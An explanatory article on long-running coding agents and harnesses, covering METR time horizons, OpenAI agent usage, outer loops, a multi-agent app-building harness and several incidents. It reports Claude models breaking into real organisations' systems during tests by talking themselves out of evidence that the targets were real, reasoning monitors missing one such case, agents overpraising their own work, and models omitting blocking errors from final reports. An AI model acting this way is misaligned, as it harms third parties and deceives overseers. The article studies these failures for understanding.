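In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. They used new, harder tasks with checkable answers because METR had found its older tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

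Progress is less impressive where no automatic check exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The software tasks are tidier than most paid work because their instructions are complete. The people who set the human times had also never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code may need much less time.

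### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. The ratio is a poor measure of how long a single run lasts, because one person can have several agents working at once.

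Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found from Codex records that more than 10% of users outside OpenAI ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This share is based on what users requested, and some of those requests may have failed.

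OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed the researchers' tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates may overstate or understate how much the agents improved, because the researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. If they stopped assigning tasks that an agent does badly, the success rate would rise even if the agent stayed the same. They may also have come to trust the agent and assigned it harder tasks, which would lower the rate. OpenAI gives a similar caution, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

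A task that an agent did not complete alone may still have succeeded with a person's help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, with or without help. This is a rough inference because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, used an agent to classify the outcomes, and in September left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

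When a researcher intervenes to tell an agent that it has misunderstood the experiment, the message enters the context much as a test result would, and it can correct a mistake that no test covers. The high intervention rate suggests that automatic observations were often not enough on longer tasks, although researchers may also have intervened to save time or because they changed their minds.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The gap may exist because monitoring consists largely of reading output and responding to it, while code for running models has to be fast and fit in with a large existing system.

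The median researcher's daily computing use for this work was worth just over $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. EconoTimes notes that some of the increase may come from more expensive models or changes to the harness.

### Outer loops

An agent can stop before the work is done, so some programmers put a second loop around the first, as OpenHands does when a user sets a goal. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a program takes a task from a queue and lets an agent work until it signals that it is finished. The program then checks whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the program sends another message to the same session, starts a new session with a different context, or gives the task to another machine.

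```
repeat:
    result = run the agent on the task
    verdict = check(result)
    if verdict is "done" or the budget is spent:
        stop
    add what the check found to the task
```

The second line contains the whole inner loop, which may take hundreds of steps.

*Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) lists the parts that make this practical. A schedule starts the runs. Each agent has its own working copy of the code, so parallel agents don't overwrite each other's changes. Written notes describe the project, connectors give access to outside tools, and subagents check the work. The program also needs a record on disk of what is done and what comes next, because the model keeps nothing between runs.

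Claude Code has commands for two kinds of outer loop. `/loop` repeats a prompt at a set interval, for example to look for new bug reports. `/goal` keeps the agent working until a condition holds, such as all the tests in one folder passing, and a separate small model checks the condition. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, has said that his job is to write such loops instead of prompting Claude directly.

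The benefit depends on how often the check accepts bad work. Suppose each attempt produces correct work with probability *p*, and the check accepts all correct work but also a share *a* of incorrect work. If the program keeps trying until the check accepts something, the chance of ending with correct work is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

With *p* at 30% and *a* at 10%, the formula gives 81%, a large improvement on a single attempt. With *a* at 50%, it gives only 46%. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but GPT-5's results at METR suggest otherwise. On a task that the model always fails, more attempts only give the check more chances to accept a wrong result.

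Ronacher finds that outer loops work very well for some jobs, including translating a program into another language, searching for ways to make code faster, and scanning for security problems. In each case the agent either transforms existing code or produces something that nobody intends to keep. Ronacher thinks this matters more than having an objective test, because even another model's opinion can be useful enough to guide the next attempt. That is plausible for an experiment, where a person can throw away a bad result, but in code that stays in use, a wrong judgment from the model leaves a fault behind.

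Ronacher has had little success with outer loops for lasting code that he cares about. He observes that models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local defence. In the catalogue repair, for example, the corrected `get_page` made the sales report fail because the report requested page 0. A model could have changed `get_page` to treat page 0 as page 1. The tests would have passed, but the function would accept a page that doesn't exist, and the mistake in `reports.py` would remain. An outer loop can add one such patch after another, making the code look more robust but harder to understand.

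Ronacher also thinks that Claude Code, used with little supervision, wrote worse code in June 2026 than his tools had the previous autumn. He blames this on runs of thirty minutes or more without human intervention. This is one programmer's experience, and he presents it partly as a matter of taste. Osmani thinks outer loops may be the future of coding agents but remains sceptical, and he warns that their token costs can vary wildly.

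### A music program built in four hours

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an outer loop that built whole applications from a request of a sentence or so. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, so he divided the job between three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser as a user would.

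In the first version, which used Claude Opus 4.5, the generator built one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it agreed with the evaluator on a written list of what the finished feature had to do. The list for the level editor of a game-making program had 27 items. If the feature scored too low on any of the evaluator's criteria, the evaluator's findings went back to the generator.

Two findings in *Harness design for long-running application development* show how specific this feedback was. A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user began and ended the drag, because nothing triggered the function that fills the area. A request to reorder an animation's frames failed because the server matched it to the address for a single frame, which came earlier in its list, and tried to read "reorder" as a frame number. A test that called the reordering function directly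 would have missed the second fault.

Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent for comparison. Its game-making program looked reasonable, but the games did not respond to the player's input. The version from the three agents was playable, though a character could overlap with the platform it landed on. Zapvol's *Multi-Agent Harness* gives the durations and costs of these two builds, shown here with those of a later music program:

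| Application | Model | Agents | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | One | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Three | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program | Opus 4.6 | Three | about 4 hours | $124 |

All three builds cost roughly $30 an hour, so the three agents cost more mainly because they worked for longer.

For the music program, Rajasekaran used a newer model and simplified the harness. The generator no longer worked feature by feature, and the evaluator examined the application only after the generator had finished. The request was for a "fully featured" program for recording and mixing music in a browser. The planner turned this into a specification, and the generator then ran for over two hours and tested its own work before handing it over.

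The evaluator's first report rated the design well but found that several central features were only for display. The specification called for recorded clips that users could drag along the timeline, control panels for the instruments and graphical editors for the effects, and the program had none of these. The generator received the report and continued. In the second round, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users could not split clips or resize them by dragging their edges.

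Using the application helps an evaluator find faults like the one in the record button, which lit up but did not record. A test that checked whether the button changed state would have passed, and a user might have believed that it was recording. The evaluator found the fault by comparing what the program did with what the specification required.

The finished program had a working mixer and timeline, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by instructing its built-in agent. The program was still far from professional quality. The evaluator couldn't hear the music, so its feedback on musical taste was of little use.

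The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It tended to test superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, but it still missed some faults in less obvious features.

These builds are demonstrations, not controlled experiments. Rajasekaran both designed the harness and judged the results. In the game-maker comparison, the three-agent version also had a planner and more than 20 times the budget, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the evaluator. The evaluator also became less useful as the models improved. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found it an unnecessary expense on work the generator could already do reliably, but still useful on harder parts.

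The harness's session restarts became unnecessary in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so an earlier harness started fresh sessions and passed written notes to them. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts.

### Files lost in a move

Incident reports become public selectively, when a user complains or a company chooses to disclose a problem, so they do not provide a failure rate. They can still show how an agent responded to the result of each action.

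On 21 July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out coding with AI. Slashdot reports that Gupta asked the agent to move the files from some earlier experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, events then unfolded like this:

1. The agent ran a command to create the folder, and the command failed.
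2. The agent continued as if the folder existed and ran commands to move the files into it.
3. The moves overwrote all but one of the files.
4. Gupta couldn't find the folder, and attempts to undo the moves failed.

The third step is possible because when a file is moved on Windows to a folder that doesn't exist, the system can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. The first file takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before it, so only the last file is left.

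The agent's explanation appears in a discussion of Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. This explanation is a guess the model generated afterwards. Its claim that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location conflicts with the database's account, in which the files were overwritten.

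The remedy depends on the cause. If the first command returned an error, the model misread or ignored it. If the command returned nothing, the harness gave the model too little information, and including an exit code in the observation might have prevented the loss. In both cases, listing the contents of the new folder before moving anything would have exposed the problem in one step. The GPT-5 run that built a website in the wrong folder failed in much the same way, but no files were lost.

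The limits on the agent's file access also made the loss harder to investigate. The agent wrote that it could not search outside the project folder, which was now empty. A sandbox that blocks access to other files can also prevent an agent from seeing what its own commands have done.

All of this comes from Gupta's own account. The AI Incident Database lists one press report, WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which draws on what Gupta published.

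### Test runs that reached real systems

Gemini CLI acted without checking, but in a more serious set of incidents, Claude models received plenty of accurate information and found reasons to dismiss it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that the models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September and examined the first three in detail.

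Each test asked a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The three models that Anthropic studied closely responded to signs of the real internet in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 at one point remarked that its surroundings seemed to be the real internet. One step later it reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable if they were, but it concluded that they were simulated and continued.
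- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped.

Anthropic reran the internal model from several points in the recorded run, and it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

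In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to the harness and how it was operated than to the models, which arguably had good reason to believe the prompt. In September it withdrew much of that defence, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

Researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. But in 72% of cases during the run, the model described the result in its reasoning as part of the simulation, so it had usually considered the question and reached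 the opposite answer.

Anthropic also restarted the model from recorded points with small changes to the history. Stronger signs that the internet was real often changed what the model wrote without changing what it did. At one restart point, they raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. A tool result stating that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

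In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect faded within a few steps:

| Steps between the reminder and the decision | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context after three steps, so the model had not lost the information. Its own continued activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did. A harness that includes a limit only once, at the start of a long run, may therefore need to repeat it just before a risky action or enforce it in the sandbox.

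Compaction also changed the model's answers, though not in a consistent direction. When researchers paused the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging this fell to nearly zero after the first compaction. After the second, it rose to about 40%, then settled at around 30%. The reason is unclear, since these results come from one run with only two compactions.

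A separate checker can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, but they caught the other two incidents. Rajasekaran's evaluator had an advantage because it examined the application itself and did not have to rely on the generator's account.

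The published numbers don't give a failure rate. The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and later about 481 million transcripts, but many of those transcripts came from other kinds of work where the same mistake could hardly occur. A replication in a simulated environment measured rates, but only for a situation designed to provoke the behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

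Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic found that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely.

### Obstacles missing from the final message

An agent can also read a result correctly but fail to report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

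Suppose the sales-report test in the catalogue repair needs a file of sample orders that isn't on the user's computer. That test returns an error, and the others pass. If the agent's final message says only that it has corrected the formula and the other tests pass, the message is accurate, but the user may assume that the sales report works. The error is recorded in the trajectory, which few users read. An outer loop that checked only the final message would also miss the error.

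OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, so the same models may report obstacles less reliably in a harness without them. A harness could also list failed commands itself next to the final message, because it already has a record of every tool result.
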